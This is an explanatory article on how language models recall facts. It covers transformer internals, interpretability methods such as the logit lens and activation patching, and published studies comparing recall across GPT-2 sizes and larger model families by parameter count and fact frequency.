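# Factual recall in language models: the effect of model size and where the facts are stored

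## What a factual association is and how a transformer completes one

Factual recall is the ability of a language model to complete a factual statement from what it learned in training, without looking anything up. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of a text. Given "The capital of Poland is", a model with good recall puts much of its probability on "Warsaw". The prompt does not contain that word, so the answer has to come from the model's parameters (or weights), which are numbers set during training. The number of parameters is the usual measure of a model's size. Researchers have mainly studied whether larger models recall facts more reliably than smaller ones, which matters to anyone choosing or building a model. They have also studied which parts of the network store and retrieve facts, which matters to anyone who wants to correct a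 wrong or outdated fact without retraining the whole model.

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple (s, r, o) of subject, relation and object, such as (Poland, capital, Warsaw). *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this notation. A factual association is a triple that a model can complete from its weights, producing the object when the prompt supplies the subject and relation. The triple has a direction, so a model that correctly completes "The capital of Poland is" may still fail on "Warsaw is the capital of". Parametric knowledge is the broader term for everything a model can recall from its weights, as opposed to what it reads in the prompt. If the prompt already mentions Warsaw, the model may have copied a correct answer from there.

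### One prompt, from tokens to probabilities

GPT-2, a family of four language models that OpenAI released in stages during 2019, should continue the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". GPT-2 is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, according to *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the family. If each word of the prompt becomes one token, the prompt has eight positions, with "Needle", the last token of the subject, at position 3 and "of" at position 8.

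The model looks up a trained vector for each token, its embedding, and adds another vector that encodes the position. In the smallest GPT-2 these vectors have 768 numbers each. The eight vectors then go through a stack of layers side by side, and the vector at one position after a given layer is that token's hidden state. A layer does not replace the hidden state. It adds to it:

h(l) = h(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

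Here h(l) is the hidden state of one token after layer l, a(l) is the output of the layer's attention part, and m(l) is the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network). The running sum at one position is called the residual stream. With 12 layers, the final vector at "of" is the starting embedding plus 24 contributions. Identifying which of the 24 pushed the answer toward "Seattle" is harder than it looks, because each contribution also depends on the ones before it.

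Attention moves information from earlier tokens to the current one, while the MLP transforms each token's vector separately. The vector at "of" starts with no information about the Space Needle, and the MLP there cannot read the vector at "Needle", so attention has to carry something forward from the subject. It could carry the identity of the landmark, with the city still to be looked up at the end of the prompt, or it could carry "Seattle", already retrieved at position 3. Much of the dispute about where models store facts is about which of these happens.

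The MLP has two weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. In the notation of Meng and colleagues:

m(l) = W_proj σ( W_fc γ( a(l) + h(l−1) ) )

The innermost function, γ, rescales the incoming vector to a standard size. W_fc then turns its 768 numbers into 3,072. The function σ leaves large positive values almost unchanged and brings negative ones to around zero, and W_proj reduces the result to 768 numbers, which go into the residual stream. Without σ, the two matrices would be equivalent to a single matrix. σ lets each of the 3,072 intermediate values switch on for some inputs and stay near zero for others, which is why some researchers treat an MLP as a memory that matches a pattern and writes out whatever belongs with it.

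After the last layer, the model takes the hidden state at "of", rescales it, and multiplies it by the embedding matrix again, this time to get one score, or logit, for each of the 50,257 tokens. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and cancels in the ratio of two tokens' probabilities, so log( p(Seattle) / p(Chicago) ) is z(Seattle) − z(Chicago). Researchers often use this logit difference because it measures the model's preference between two answers regardless of what else the model might have written. For an answer of several tokens, the model appends each chosen token to the input and runs again.

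### The GPT-2 family

All four GPT-2 models share this design but differ in depth and width. The layer counts and widths in the table below come from Radford and colleagues. Their parameter counts (117M, 345M, 762M and 1,542M) were wrong, though they still appear in the literature, so the table uses the corrected figures from OpenAI's six-month follow-up on the release.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Width of the hidden state | Weights in the MLP matrices |
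|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 12 | 768 | 57M |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 24 | 1,024 | 201M |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 36 | 1,280 | 472M |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 48 | 1,600 | 983M |

The last column is calculated from two matrices per layer, each measuring the width by four times the width. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) gives the small model's total parameter count as 768(50,257 + 1,024) + 12(12·768² + 13·768), or about 124.4 million, where the first term covers the token and position embeddings. The same formula with the other widths and depths reproduces the other three totals to the nearest million, so the factor of four holds across the family.

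Embeddings take up nearly a third of GPT-2 small's parameters but only about 15% of GPT-2 medium's. From small to medium, the total parameter count grows 2.9 times and the MLP weights grow 3.6 times. If facts are stored in the MLPs, the total count understates the difference between these two models. All four GPT-2 models were trained on the same text, WebText, which contains about 8 million web pages linked by Reddit users, excluding Wikipedia pages. But depth and width both increase at every step in size, so we can't tell which one caused a gap in recall between two sizes.

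### Reading and changing hidden states

The logit lens reads a hidden state from a middle layer as if it were the final one. Because every layer adds to the same running sum, one can take the vector at "of" after layer 6, convert it directly to probabilities, and see which next token is already most likely. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposed this in 2020, in *interpreting GPT*, and tried it on GPT-2 XL. Early layers often gave nonsense, or a word that was merely the right part of speech. By the middle of the network the model's eventual answer usually ranked high, and later layers refined the order. As nostalgebraist warned, the lens recovers only part of what a hidden state holds. It also works reasonably on GPT-2 but extracts little from GPT-Neo, BLOOM or OPT 125M, according to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023). If "Seattle" doesn't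 show up at a middle layer, the lens may have failed to detect it.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector in one run with the vector from another run, and the researcher observes how the output changes. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain it with two landmarks. Run the model on "The Louvre is in" and save its internal vectors. Then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one vector, such as the output of one MLP layer, with the saved one. If the output moves from "Rome" toward "Paris", that vector carried something that separates the two landmarks. Then repeat for every layer and position of interest. Parts of the network that treat both prompts alike, such as whatever registers that a place name should follow, will not show up at all. (Causal tracing, the variant behind the best-known claims about where facts sit, corrupts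 the subject with random noise instead of swapping in another one.)

The direction of copying also matters. Copying a vector from an intact run into a corrupted one tests whether that vector is enough to restore the right answer, while copying in the other direction tests whether the model needs the original vector. The output can stay unchanged in the first test because two components have to work together and only one was restored, and in the second because another component can produce the answer alone. An unchanged output therefore does not establish that the relevant information was somewhere else, although the beginners' account in *PatchLens* (2026) draws that conclusion. Zhang and Nanda also found, in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), that the choice of corruption method and metric can change what an experiment appears to show.

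### What "reliable" can mean

The claim that larger models recall facts more reliably combines several properties, and evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the others. The simplest is coverage, which is how many facts from a given list the model completes correctly. Coverage depends heavily on the list, since capitals of countries are easier to recall than authors of minor novels. It also ignores how strongly the model prefers the right answer. One model may give "Seattle" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.15, just ahead of "Portland". Both answers count as correct, but a much smaller disturbance would change the second model's answer.

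A model may also complete one wording of a fact and fail on another, or stop giving the right answer when the prompt contradicts it. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and Muller, 2026) tested 31 models on prompts that contradict a fact, such as "The capital of Poland is London. Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". An answer of "Warsaw" comes from the weights and "London" from the prompt. Answering from the weights is not obviously better. Argentina held the men's football World Cup until the 2026 final, and a model trained before then ought to answer from a prompt that reports Spain's win. A model can also score low on answering from the weights because it never learned the fact, so the researchers measured recall without the contradiction as well.

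Their results also show that the effect of a contradiction depends heavily on the prompt's wording. Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba with 14 billion parameters, kept to the memorised capital in 0.0% of the contradicted prompts when they ended in the question-and-answer form above. The figure was 71.0% with the plain ending "The capital of Poland is" and 95.0% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The weights were identical throughout, so testing only one wording would have given a badly misleading picture of how this model behaves.

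GPT-2 was trained only to predict the next token, so it assigns probability to possible answers even when it does not know the right one. Radford and colleagues list the 30 answers to factual questions that GPT-2 XL was most confident in, and eight are wrong. It named California as the largest US state by land area with a probability of 59.2%, and Montana as the state on Montana's western border with 52.3%. The probabilities were still informative. GPT-2 XL answered only 4.1% of all the questions correctly, but 63.1% of the 1% it was most confident about. A user could discard answers below a chosen probability, but the model itself would not be declining to answer.

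### Scoring an answer

Measuring any of these properties requires a rule for what counts as a correct answer. Under the strict rule, the model passes if the most probable token right after the prompt is the start of the right answer. This takes one run and leaves little to interpret, but it fails a model that would have written "downtown Seattle". A more forgiving rule lets the model write a short text and searches it for the answer. Fouilhé and colleagues generate up to ten tokens, always taking the most probable one. They also use a third rule, which compares the probability of the right answer with that of one wrong candidate and counts a success if the right one is higher. Guessing scores 50% on this last rule and close to zero on the other two.

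The rules can give different results for the same model. Suppose that after "The Space Needle is in the city of" a model gives "Chicago" a probability of 0.12, "Seattle" 0.08 and "Paris" 0.01, with the rest spread thinly over other tokens. The model fails the top-next-token rule, and very likely fails on generated text too, since the text will start with "Chicago". Under the comparison rule, it passes if the wrong candidate is "Paris", with a logit difference of about +2.1, but fails if it is "Chicago", with a difference of about −0.4. Whether the model counts as knowing where the Space Needle is therefore depends on the rule and, under the comparison rule, on the choice of wrong candidate.

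Real measurements diverge in the same way. When Fouilhé and colleagues asked the GPT-2 models who wrote certain books, with no contradiction in the prompt, the generated text contained the right name 0% of the time. When the right author was compared with a random wrong one, the same models scored at least 50%. The researchers take this as a sign that the weights favour the right author even when the model cannot produce the name. They may be right, but random guessing would also score 50%, so a score near that level is weak evidence of knowledge. On the contradicted prompts, the two rules gave very similar rates of memorised answers, with a correlation of about 0.98. A correlation that high means that the two rates rise and fall together, but they could still differ widely on hard facts.

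The choice of measure also affects where a fact appears to be stored. Heimersheim and Nanda patched GPT-2 medium layer by layer on "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of" and plotted several measures of the same outputs. The rank of the right answer jumped at around layer 15. Its probability jumped at around layer 17, where the logit difference rose only modestly. Someone could defend either layer as the one where the fact "appears". Probability can mislead because adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most for this kind of search, but they caution that a patch that damages the model can also improve this score by lowering the wrong answer's logit.

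## GPT-2 small and medium on simple factual prompts

GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium were trained on the same web pages, so if size helps, GPT-2 medium should complete more facts correctly. Published results suggest that it does for capitals, but the gap is small, and few researchers have tested both models on the same factual prompts and listed the scores. Some of the models' apparent failures to recall a fact also come from the prompt's wording.

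### Recall without a contradiction

Fouilhé and colleagues measured plain recall alongside the contradicted prompts described above. Their 31 models include all four GPT-2 sizes and seven sizes of Pythia, a family that the research group EleutherAI trained on a single large text collection. The rest are Qwen3 and Mistral's Ministral-3 models. Each model completed 2,146 short prompts, one per fact, such as "The capital of Hungary is" or an athlete's name followed by "plays the sport of". The facts cover six relations: 218 capitals, 532 athletes' sports, 500 book authors, 500 company headquarters, 203 company founders and 193 official languages. The scores below come from searching the generated text.

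Pythia-160M, the model closest in size to GPT-2 small, scored 13% overall. Pythia-12B, with 75 times as many parameters, scored 53%, about four times as high. These totals depend heavily on the mix of questions. Models with at least 1.4 billion parameters got 85% or more on capitals and official languages, but those two relations make up only 19% of the questions. Authors, headquarters and founders are much harder and make up 56%.

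The researchers describe recall as rising with parameter count throughout. They plot the GPT-2 scores without listing the numbers, so the exact increase from small to medium is not given. On book authors, however, every GPT-2 size scored 0%.

The comparison with a random wrong answer adds little, because the researchers report only that the scores were 50% or more for every model and relation. With 500 authors, guessing would score between about 46% and 54% in 95% of attempts. A score of 60% would therefore be good evidence of knowledge, but "50% or more" also covers scores such as 51%, which would be no evidence.

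### Recall against a false statement

More exact figures for GPT-2 come from the contradicted prompts. Fouilhé and colleagues took this test from *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023) and paired each of the 218 countries with nearly every other country's capital, which gave 47,299 prompts. They sorted the countries into ten equal groups by how often the country's name appears in ordinary text. The first column below is the average of the ten groups.

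| Model | Memorised capital, all countries | Least-mentioned tenth | Most-mentioned tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 5% | 8.8% | 5.8% |
| GPT-2 medium | 7% | 4.4% | 9.2% |
| GPT-2 large | 13% | 4.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 5.8% | 54.7% |

GPT-2 medium gave the memorised capital only about two percentage points more often than GPT-2 small. It was behind in the four least-mentioned groups and ahead in the other six, with its largest lead (17.0% against 3.5%) in the second most-mentioned group. The smaller model's lead on obscure countries is surprising, and may be because some small countries share a name with their capital, as Monaco and San Marino do. For these countries, a text search would count a model that merely repeated the question as having recalled the capital.

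The effect of size is summarised with a rank correlation, which is +1.00 if the larger model always scores higher and −1.00 if it always scores lower. For capitals it is +1.00 over the four GPT-2 models. This result is weaker than it sounds, because four models in random order have a 1 in 24 chance of producing it. The coefficient also doesn't measure the size of each step, so the step from small to medium counts as much as the step from large to XL, which is about nine times bigger.

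The correlation for athletes' sports and official languages is −0.20, which is no trend across four models. For authors, headquarters and founders, no GPT-2 model gave the memorised answer, so a correlation cannot be calculated. The models failed on authors because they could not produce the names even when the prompt contained no contradiction.

Across all six relations, GPT-2 medium repeated the false statement in 94% of cases and GPT-2 small in 90%. By this measure, medium gave its memorised answers slightly less often than small, although it gave more memorised capitals. In most other model families, by contrast, larger models gave more memorised answers. The GPT-2 results support a modest advantage for medium on capitals but provide little evidence about its recall of other facts.

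### Facts a model has stored but does not produce

Even without a false statement in the prompt, a model may not immediately give an answer that its weights contain. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) gave GPT-2 medium the prompt "Q: What is the capital of Poland? A:". The model continued with "The capital of Poland is Warsaw", so its most probable next token was "The" rather than "Warsaw".

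The three scoring rules treat this response differently:

- Under the strict rule the model fails, because the token right after the prompt is not the start of "Warsaw".
- Under the generated-text rule it passes, because "Warsaw" is the sixth word of the continuation and the search covers ten tokens.
- Under the comparison rule "The" plays no part. If "Warsaw" had a probability of 1% right after the prompt and "London" 0.01%, the model would pass with a logit difference of +4.6, even though both names were unlikely. (These two probabilities are invented for illustration.)

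Under the strict rule, this would count as a gap in GPT-2 medium's knowledge of capitals. Merullo and colleagues also gave the model the same question after one solved example, about Somalia and Mogadishu. "Warsaw" then became the most probable next token at layer 19 and remained so through the last layer. (Layers are usually numbered from 0, so the last is layer 23 in GPT-2 medium and layer 11 in GPT-2 small.) The example contains nothing about Poland, but it showed the model that a bare city name should follow "A:".

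A prompt that ends in "is" also allows several continuations. "The capital of Poland is" can continue with "Warsaw", but also with "the largest city in the country" or "not as old as Kraków". In training, the penalty for each token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs. If web pages follow those words with "Warsaw" one time in five, the best possible prediction gives "Warsaw" 20%, no matter how well the model has stored the fact.

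### Lower probabilities in the last layer

The network's final layers can make an answer less probable than it was in earlier layers. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) studies this most closely in GPT-2 small, and also tests GPT-2 medium and large and Meta's OPT-1.3B and Llama-2-7B. The main test combined 15 well-known countries with 15 wordings, such as "As we all know, the capital of X is", to make 225 prompts.

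The hidden state at the end of the prompt was read with the logit lens. In GPT-2 small, the country's name became prominent at layer 9, where its probability could reach 50%, and the capital overtook it at layer 10. Layer 11 then lowered the probabilities of both. The capital's probability averaged 13.41% after that layer's attention and 5.53% after its MLP.

Lv and colleagues traced the drop to both parts of the layer. The attention part of each layer has heads that work in parallel, 12 in GPT-2 small and 16 in GPT-2 medium. Most heads in the last layer of GPT-2 small attended to the first token of the prompt, whatever it was, and some added common tokens such as "and", "the" or a full stop to the residual stream. When the researchers blocked this attention, the capital's probability after the attention part rose from 13.41% to 31.68%.

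They approximated the MLP's output as a weighted sum of the attention heads' outputs plus a constant vector. In GPT-2 small, this constant pointed in nearly the same direction as the average word of the training text, weighted by frequency (cosine similarity 0.933, where 1 means an identical direction). They then subtracted the constant. With both corrections, the final probability of the capital rose from 5.53% to 25.93%.

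An appendix to the same paper gives 15.51% as the starting point for the second correction. The numbers are consistent if 15.51% is the final probability after the attention correction alone. If so, each correction contributes about 10 percentage points.

The researchers call this a mechanism against overconfidence, since training heavily penalizes confident wrong answers. They describe their account of the last MLP as anecdotal because they could check it against word frequencies only in the GPT-2 family. The corrections show that parts of the last layer were lowering the capital's probability. But "suppression" may be a misleading word. If the next word is often "not" or "the", moving probability toward common words helps the model predict text, even though it makes the model worse at answering factual questions.

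GPT-2 medium behaves similarly. The capital first overtakes the country at layer 15, and in the last layer the relevant part of the MLP's constant points away from the right answer and toward the average word, with a cosine similarity of 0.976. This helps explain why either model may fail to give a fact it has stored, but not why one would fail more often than the other. That would require evidence that the last layer of GPT-2 small lowers the right answer more, which a direction in the hidden state does not measure. Size may matter in larger models, since the attention heads in the last layer of Llama-2-7B raised the right answer on balance, although the MLP in that layer still lowered it.

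Wording also had a large effect on recall of the same facts. When Lv and colleagues changed "the capital of X is" to "X's capital is", the country's probability at layer 9 of GPT-2 small fell from as much as 50% to 5%, and "located" became the top token there for almost every prompt. Adding a solved example removed the difference between the two wordings. A test that used only the second wording, without examples, would have greatly underestimated how well GPT-2 small could recall these facts.

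If the last layer lowered the logits for two cities by the same amount, the difference between them would not show that layer's effect.

### Why researchers use GPT-2 medium, and how it scores

Much of the work on how facts move through a network uses GPT-2 medium, mostly for practical reasons. Merullo and colleagues limited their detailed analysis to this model because they had to work out by hand where to intervene. They also tracked the intermediate predictions of other models, from GPT-2 small to BLOOM (176 billion parameters), using only the questions each model answered correctly. The comparison therefore shows how the models reach correct answers, but not how often they do.

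Computing time is probably a factor too. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, studied circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs that can do a task without the rest of the network. To find one, they removed connections one at a time and kept those whose removal clearly lowered the probability of the right answer. This took one to two days for a single relation on GPT-2 medium.

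*Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) uses GPT-2 small for comparability, because earlier interpretability studies used it most often. It selected 10,000 factual prompts that GPT-2 small already completed correctly. This filter makes sense for studying how recall works, but it makes the model's accuracy on these prompts 100% by construction.

The accuracy figures that these researchers do report for GPT-2 medium vary enormously:

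| Facts | How the researchers asked and scored | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Question with no example, answer must come at once | 5.6% | Merullo and colleagues |
| Capitals | The same, with late MLP outputs replaced | 33.0% | Merullo and colleagues |
| Official languages | Question after one solved example | 71.2% | Merullo and colleagues |
| Official languages | No example, answer among the ten likeliest tokens | 16% | Yao and colleagues |
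| Landmarks' countries | No example, answer among the ten likeliest tokens | 16% | Yao and colleagues |
| Capitals | No example, answer among the ten likeliest tokens | 0% | Yao and colleagues |

In the second row, Merullo and colleagues replaced the outputs of the MLPs in layers 19 to 23 with a vector saved while the model was answering a different capital question. They used the same vector for every country, so it could not have supplied each country's capital. Its main effect was to push the model to name a capital immediately, and accuracy rose almost sixfold. At least a quarter of the capitals on their list could therefore be recovered from a model that had appeared to lack them.

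The results for official languages are harder to reconcile. GPT-2 medium scored 71.2% after one example but 16% without one, even though the test without an example accepted the correct answer anywhere in the model's top ten. The missing example must account for some of this gap. The choice of facts probably accounts for some as well, because Yao and colleagues first picked out facts that the model gets right to build their circuits, and the scores in the table come from a separate test set. The 0% for capitals is therefore a poor estimate of how many capitals GPT-2 medium knows in general.

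Yao and colleagues also ran their circuits alone, with more than 90% of the network's connections removed. The score on landmarks' countries rose from 16% to 36%, and on official languages from 16% to 75%. They suggest that the rest of the network had been adding noise that hid the facts. This fits the other evidence that a model can store a fact without producing it. But they built the language circuit from prompts whose answers are all languages, so it may simply favour the names of widely spoken ones. Such a circuit would often place the right language among its top ten answers, whether or not it connected the language with the country. The score on capitals, where each country needs its own answer, stayed at 0%. Testing whether the right language ranks first would help to separate these explanations.

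### What a handful of prompts can show

Anyone can download both models and test them on a few facts. If GPT-2 medium completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" and GPT-2 small does not, then the two models differ on that wording under the scoring rule used. The prompt is also a good candidate for activation patching. But the failure of GPT-2 small would not show that it lacks the fact, because adding a single solved example to the prompt can change the result a lot.

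The number of correct answers on a short list of prompts is weak evidence that one model recalls facts better than another. Suppose that GPT-2 medium answers 11 of 20 prompts correctly and GPT-2 small answers 7. Both models are right on 6 prompts and wrong on 8. On the remaining 6, only medium is right on 5 and only small is right on 1. If each model were equally likely to win each of those 6, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time, so the gap of 20 percentage points could easily be luck.

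The 225 prompts used by Lv and colleagues are rewordings of facts about only 15 capitals, all of large or famous countries. They are enough to show that an effect survives changes of wording, but not how well GPT-2 small recalls the world's capitals in general, let alone facts about landmarks or languages.

Testing more prompts would not make up for having only two models. OpenAI released one GPT-2 small and one GPT-2 medium, and a second training run of either might have learned a somewhat different set of facts. Separating the effect of size from this variation would require training both designs several times on the same text. *Emergence of Episodic Memory in Transformers* (2025) trained both from scratch with identical settings to study attention, but on only 117 million tokens of text. A fair test of factual recall would need much more text, because a model cannot learn a fact that is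 missing from its training text.

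## How factual recall rises with model size and with how often a fact appears

The effect of size is clearer in tests that cover a wider range than GPT-2 small and medium. Within a family of models, the larger ones recall more facts, often many more. But every model tends to recall common facts better than rare ones, and even the largest models may fail to recall a fact that few documents mention.

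### Early measurements by size

LAMA, an early test of factual recall, turns facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___". Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues introduced it in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019) and counted an answer as correct if the model ranked the right word first among about 21,000 candidates. They tested two sizes of BERT, a Google model that fills gaps using the words on both sides. BERT-base has 110 million parameters and BERT-large has 340 million. Google trained both on Wikipedia and a collection of books.

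On the largest set of facts, BERT-base scored 31.1% and BERT-large 32.3%. The gap may be so small because many of the answers are easy to guess. Always giving the most common answer for each relation would score 22.0%. For relations where each subject has its own answer, such as capitals, that strategy scores only 1.8%, and the gap between the models was wider, with BERT-base at 68.0% and BERT-large at 74.5%.

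Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, used ordinary questions instead. They trained Google's T5 models to answer without consulting documents, a task called closed-book question answering. On TriviaQA, a set of questions from quiz websites, the score rose steadily from 29.1% at 220 million parameters to 50.1% at 11 billion.

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, the widest range in these early tests. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) report its scores in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. Each prompt contained 64 solved examples. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into a search engine.

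| GPT-3 model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 125M | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| 350M | 16.3% | 4.5% |
| 760M | 26.5% | 7.9% |
| 1.3B | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| 2.7B | 42.3% | 13.2% |
| 6.7B | 51.6% | 17.0% |
| 13B | 57.5% | 21.0% |
| 175B | 71.2% | 29.9% |

The two smallest models are almost exactly the size of GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, and the larger one scores more than twice as high on both tests. *Scaling Language Models*, a 2021 paper on DeepMind's Gopher models, shows a similar increase on TriviaQA with one solved example, from 2.1% at 117 million parameters to 5.8% at 417 million. The medium size therefore does better on general trivia, but both sizes get most questions wrong.

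On TriviaQA, GPT-3 gained about 25 percentage points from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters and another 25 from 1.3 billion to 13 billion. The next increase, to 175 billion, was slightly more than tenfold but added only 14 points. The growth was smooth, as Brown and colleagues say, but it had begun to slow.

Automatic scoring in such tests marks some correct answers wrong. Roberts and colleagues read 150 answers on Natural Questions that had been marked wrong. In 40 of them, the model had phrased the answer differently from the answer key or had given a correct answer missing from the key. Another 17 questions had no definite answer without more context. Scores like those in the table therefore tend to understate the models' factual recall.

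Training text can also matter more than size. Roberts and colleagues trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 further to fill in missing names and dates in Wikipedia sentences, and its TriviaQA score rose from 50.1% to 60.5%. Going from 3 billion to 11 billion parameters had added only 6.7 points. The largest Gopher model, with 280 billion parameters, scored slightly below GPT-3 on Natural Questions, and its developers suspect that GPT-3 was trained on more of Wikipedia. Meta's 13-billion-parameter model was competitive with GPT-3 on both TriviaQA and Natural Questions, according to *LLaMA* (2023).

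### Counting the documents behind an answer

If training text matters this much, a model should be more likely to recall a fact that the text mentions often. Petroni and colleagues had already found that BERT-large did better when the right answer was a common word in its training text, but that could simply mean that the model favours common words.

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer. For the question of where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The method is rough, since when the researchers read a sample of 300 such documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

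Even so, the count predicted accuracy well. The open model BLOOM-176B answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when around 10 documents mentioned both names, and over 55% when around 10,000 did. For questions with fewer than five such documents, the number of mentions of the subject alone or the answer alone no longer predicted accuracy, so recall seems to depend on the two names appearing together.

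Questions about rare facts aren't unusually hard to understand. Kandpal and colleagues looked at how well people answered questions from Natural Questions when they could read the relevant Wikipedia text, and people did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents in the training data.

The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice, once on a large collection of web pages and once on the same collection without any of the documents relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had few. This is good evidence that the documents cause the recall. But because the researchers removed every relevant document, the experiment doesn't show how accuracy would change if a fact appeared 1,000 times instead of 10.

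### Do larger models recall rare facts?

Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022), in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, studied the same question with PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about people, places and works. They measured a subject's popularity by the monthly views of its Wikipedia page. Larger models did better overall: a 20-billion-parameter model scored 25% and GPT-3 scored 35%. But on the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%, the 20-billion-parameter model 16% and GPT-3 19%. They concluded that scaling mainly improves recall of popular facts. Similarly, on contradicted prompts, the largest GPT-2 model outperformed the smaller ones only for countries that texts mention often.

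Kandpal and colleagues viewed scaling more favourably, calling it "highly beneficial" for rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, the accuracy of the BLOOM models rose steadily with the logarithm of their parameter count.

These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because they cover different ranges of model size. The BLOOM models range from 560 million to 176 billion parameters, a factor of more than 300, while Mallen and colleagues' scores for unpopular questions start at 6 billion. Guessing also hides part of the effect in PopQA. A model can often guess a person's country from their name, or answer with the most common colour, without knowing anything about the subject. If most of the 15% came from guesses like these, a rise to 19% could be a large relative increase in the number of rare facts that the model actually recalls.

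Both groups agree that larger models alone will not solve the problem. Kandpal and colleagues extended their line for rare facts and estimated that BLOOM would need over 10^18 parameters to match people who can read the relevant text, though their introduction gives 10^15 as an example. The line fits the existing models closely, but the estimate extends it by almost seven powers of ten, so it is best taken to mean only that far too many parameters would be needed.

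A small model can do much better if it can read the answer. With a retrieved Wikipedia paragraph in the prompt, a model of 2.7 billion parameters beat unaided GPT-3 on the least popular questions in PopQA. The small model must have understood many of those questions well enough but lacked the facts to answer them.

### A formula for size and frequency together

In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) combined both influences in one formula. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from "energy", with about 8.6 million works in the scholarly catalogue OpenAlex, to "school dropout prevention in rural areas", with 32 works. The models produced 8,913 references, which an automated service called SourceVerify checked against OpenAlex, Google Scholar and other sources.

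The service compares the title, authors, year, venue and identifier (such as a DOI) with the published record. A correct field scores +1, a contradicted field −1 and an unconfirmed field 0, with partial credit for abbreviations and incomplete matches. The title and identifier each have a weight of 0.25, the authors 0.20, and the year and venue 0.15 each. If a model gives the right title, authors and year but the wrong journal, and leaves out the identifier, its score is (0.25 + 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15) / 0.75, or 0.60.

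Another language model, Kimi K2, then scored the reference's relevance to the topic as 1 (relevant), 0.5 (partly relevant) or 0 (not relevant). Quality is the product of the two scores, so a perfectly recalled paper on the wrong topic scores zero.

Smith and colleagues fitted their formula to 16 dense models, which are models that use all their parameters for every token. The models came from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families and had between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters:

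quality = σ( 1.48 log10 P + 0.46 log10 S − 5.19 )

Here P is the number of parameters, S is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The σ inside an MLP is a different function. The paper defines P only as the parameter count, but it has to be in billions, because entering 8,000,000,000 instead of 8 for a model with 8 billion parameters would give a nearly perfect predicted score on every topic.

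For an 8-billion-parameter model on climate change, a topic with about 1.2 million works, the calculation is:

1.48 × 0.903 + 0.46 × 6.079 − 5.19 = −1.06, and σ(−1.06) = 0.26

The same calculation for other sizes and for the rarest topic gives these values:

| Parameters | Climate change (S = 1,200,000) | Rural dropout prevention (S = 32) |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| 70B | 0.58 | 0.15 |
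| 405B | 0.81 | 0.35 |

From 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, quality rises by 0.55 on the common topic, a threefold increase, and by 0.31 on the rare one, a more than eightfold increase. So whether size "mainly helps with common facts" depends partly on whether the gain is measured as a difference or a ratio.

The formula also gives the number of works a topic needs before a model reaches a quality of 0.5. A model with 405 billion parameters needs about 780, and one with 70 billion needs about 220,000. An 8-billion-parameter model would need about 240 million, far more than even the broadest topic in the test had.

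Model size has the larger coefficient. Ten times as many parameters add 1.48 inside the brackets, and it would take over 1,600 times as many publications to add the same amount. S counts publications on a whole topic, and more of them bring new facts to learn as well as more repetition of old ones, so its smaller coefficient doesn't mean that repeating a single fact has little effect.

### How well the formula fits

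The formula explains 59.9% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42.1%, and topic frequency adds another 17.8%. The fit is better within a single model family, where size and quality follow a straight line on a logarithmic scale (R² between 0.74 and 0.94), but some families contributed only three models.

Much of the remaining variation comes from differences between models of similar size. Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.322 and Qwen3 8B scored 0.054. Mistral Large 2 has 123 billion parameters but scored 0.364, well below Llama 3.1 70B at 0.607. Llama 3.3 70B, a later release of the same size, scored only 0.446. Someone choosing a model for factual recall by its parameter count could easily choose the wrong one.

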